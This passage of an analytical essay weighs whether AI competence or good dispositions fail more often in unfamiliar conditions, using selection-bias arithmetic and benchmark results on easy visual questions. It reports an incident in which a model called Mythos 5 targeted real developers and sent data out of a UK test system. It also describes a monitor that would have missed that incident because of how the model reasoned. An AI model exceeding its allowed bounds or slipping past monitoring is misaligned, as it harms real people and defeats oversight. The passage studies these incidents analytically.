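The known incidents are also a selected sample, because people investigate the ones they notice. AISI found this one when its security staff saw unusual data leaving a test system. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior. Anthropic's first search of its own tests missed one of its four incidents, although a later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Some misconduct may be especially hard to notice. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested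 would have missed the company's Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the incident as involving no real systems.

Selection also favors the very pattern in question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 agents work in unfamiliar conditions, that 20 percent of them lose their competence and 5 percent lose their good dispositions, and that these failures are independent. Then

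- 760 agents do the job properly
- 190 fail harmlessly, because only their competence has failed
- 40 do something harmful and do it well
- 10 attempt something harmful but are too confused to get anywhere.

Only the 40 cases that combine intact skill with a bad disposition are likely to cause a serious incident, so every serious incident would show that pattern, even though competence had failed four times as often. AISI's replays and scenarios partly avoid this problem because they also count the runs in which a model behaved well, but the researchers designed them around an incident that somebody had already noticed.

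### Uneven competence

Advanced models also fail in unexpected places, including on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, like how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8 percent when a family counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants.

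Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The five models also solved every family at least once in repeated tries, so they had the abilities but did not always use them.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five existing models had got wrong at least once, and they favored failures that people would find absurd. Because of this selection, their benchmark shows that models can be unreliable on easy questions, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

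Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Some visual skills seem to be missing. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), models given three tries at counting questions solved 16 percent on average, and 61.8 percent of the questions were not solved by any model. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), perception errors accounted for 53 percent of 8,573 failures by 24 models, and abstract reasoning errors for only 5 percent. These results make it unsafe to assume that an advanced model's competence stays intact in unfamiliar situations. They don't show that competence generalizes worse than dispositions, because none of the benchmarks compares performance before and after a known distribution shift.

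People also tend to judge competence and conduct by different standards. A model gets credit for a difficult proof if it finds one once, but a single serious attack is enough to show that its disposition is unreliable. That makes sense for safety, but it exaggerates any gap between the two. Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs in AISI's July exercise. At that rate, if the runs were independent, it would stay within bounds at least once in four runs more than 99 percent of the time, and in all four about 39 percent of the time. The best models in *Humanity's First Exam* scored 100 percent when one success was enough, which is close to the first figure. Their 85.8 percent for consistency is far above the second, but counting mugs, as in that exam, is much easier than a long hacking exercise. A fairer comparison would score competence and conduct in the same runs, by the same standard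 of consistency.
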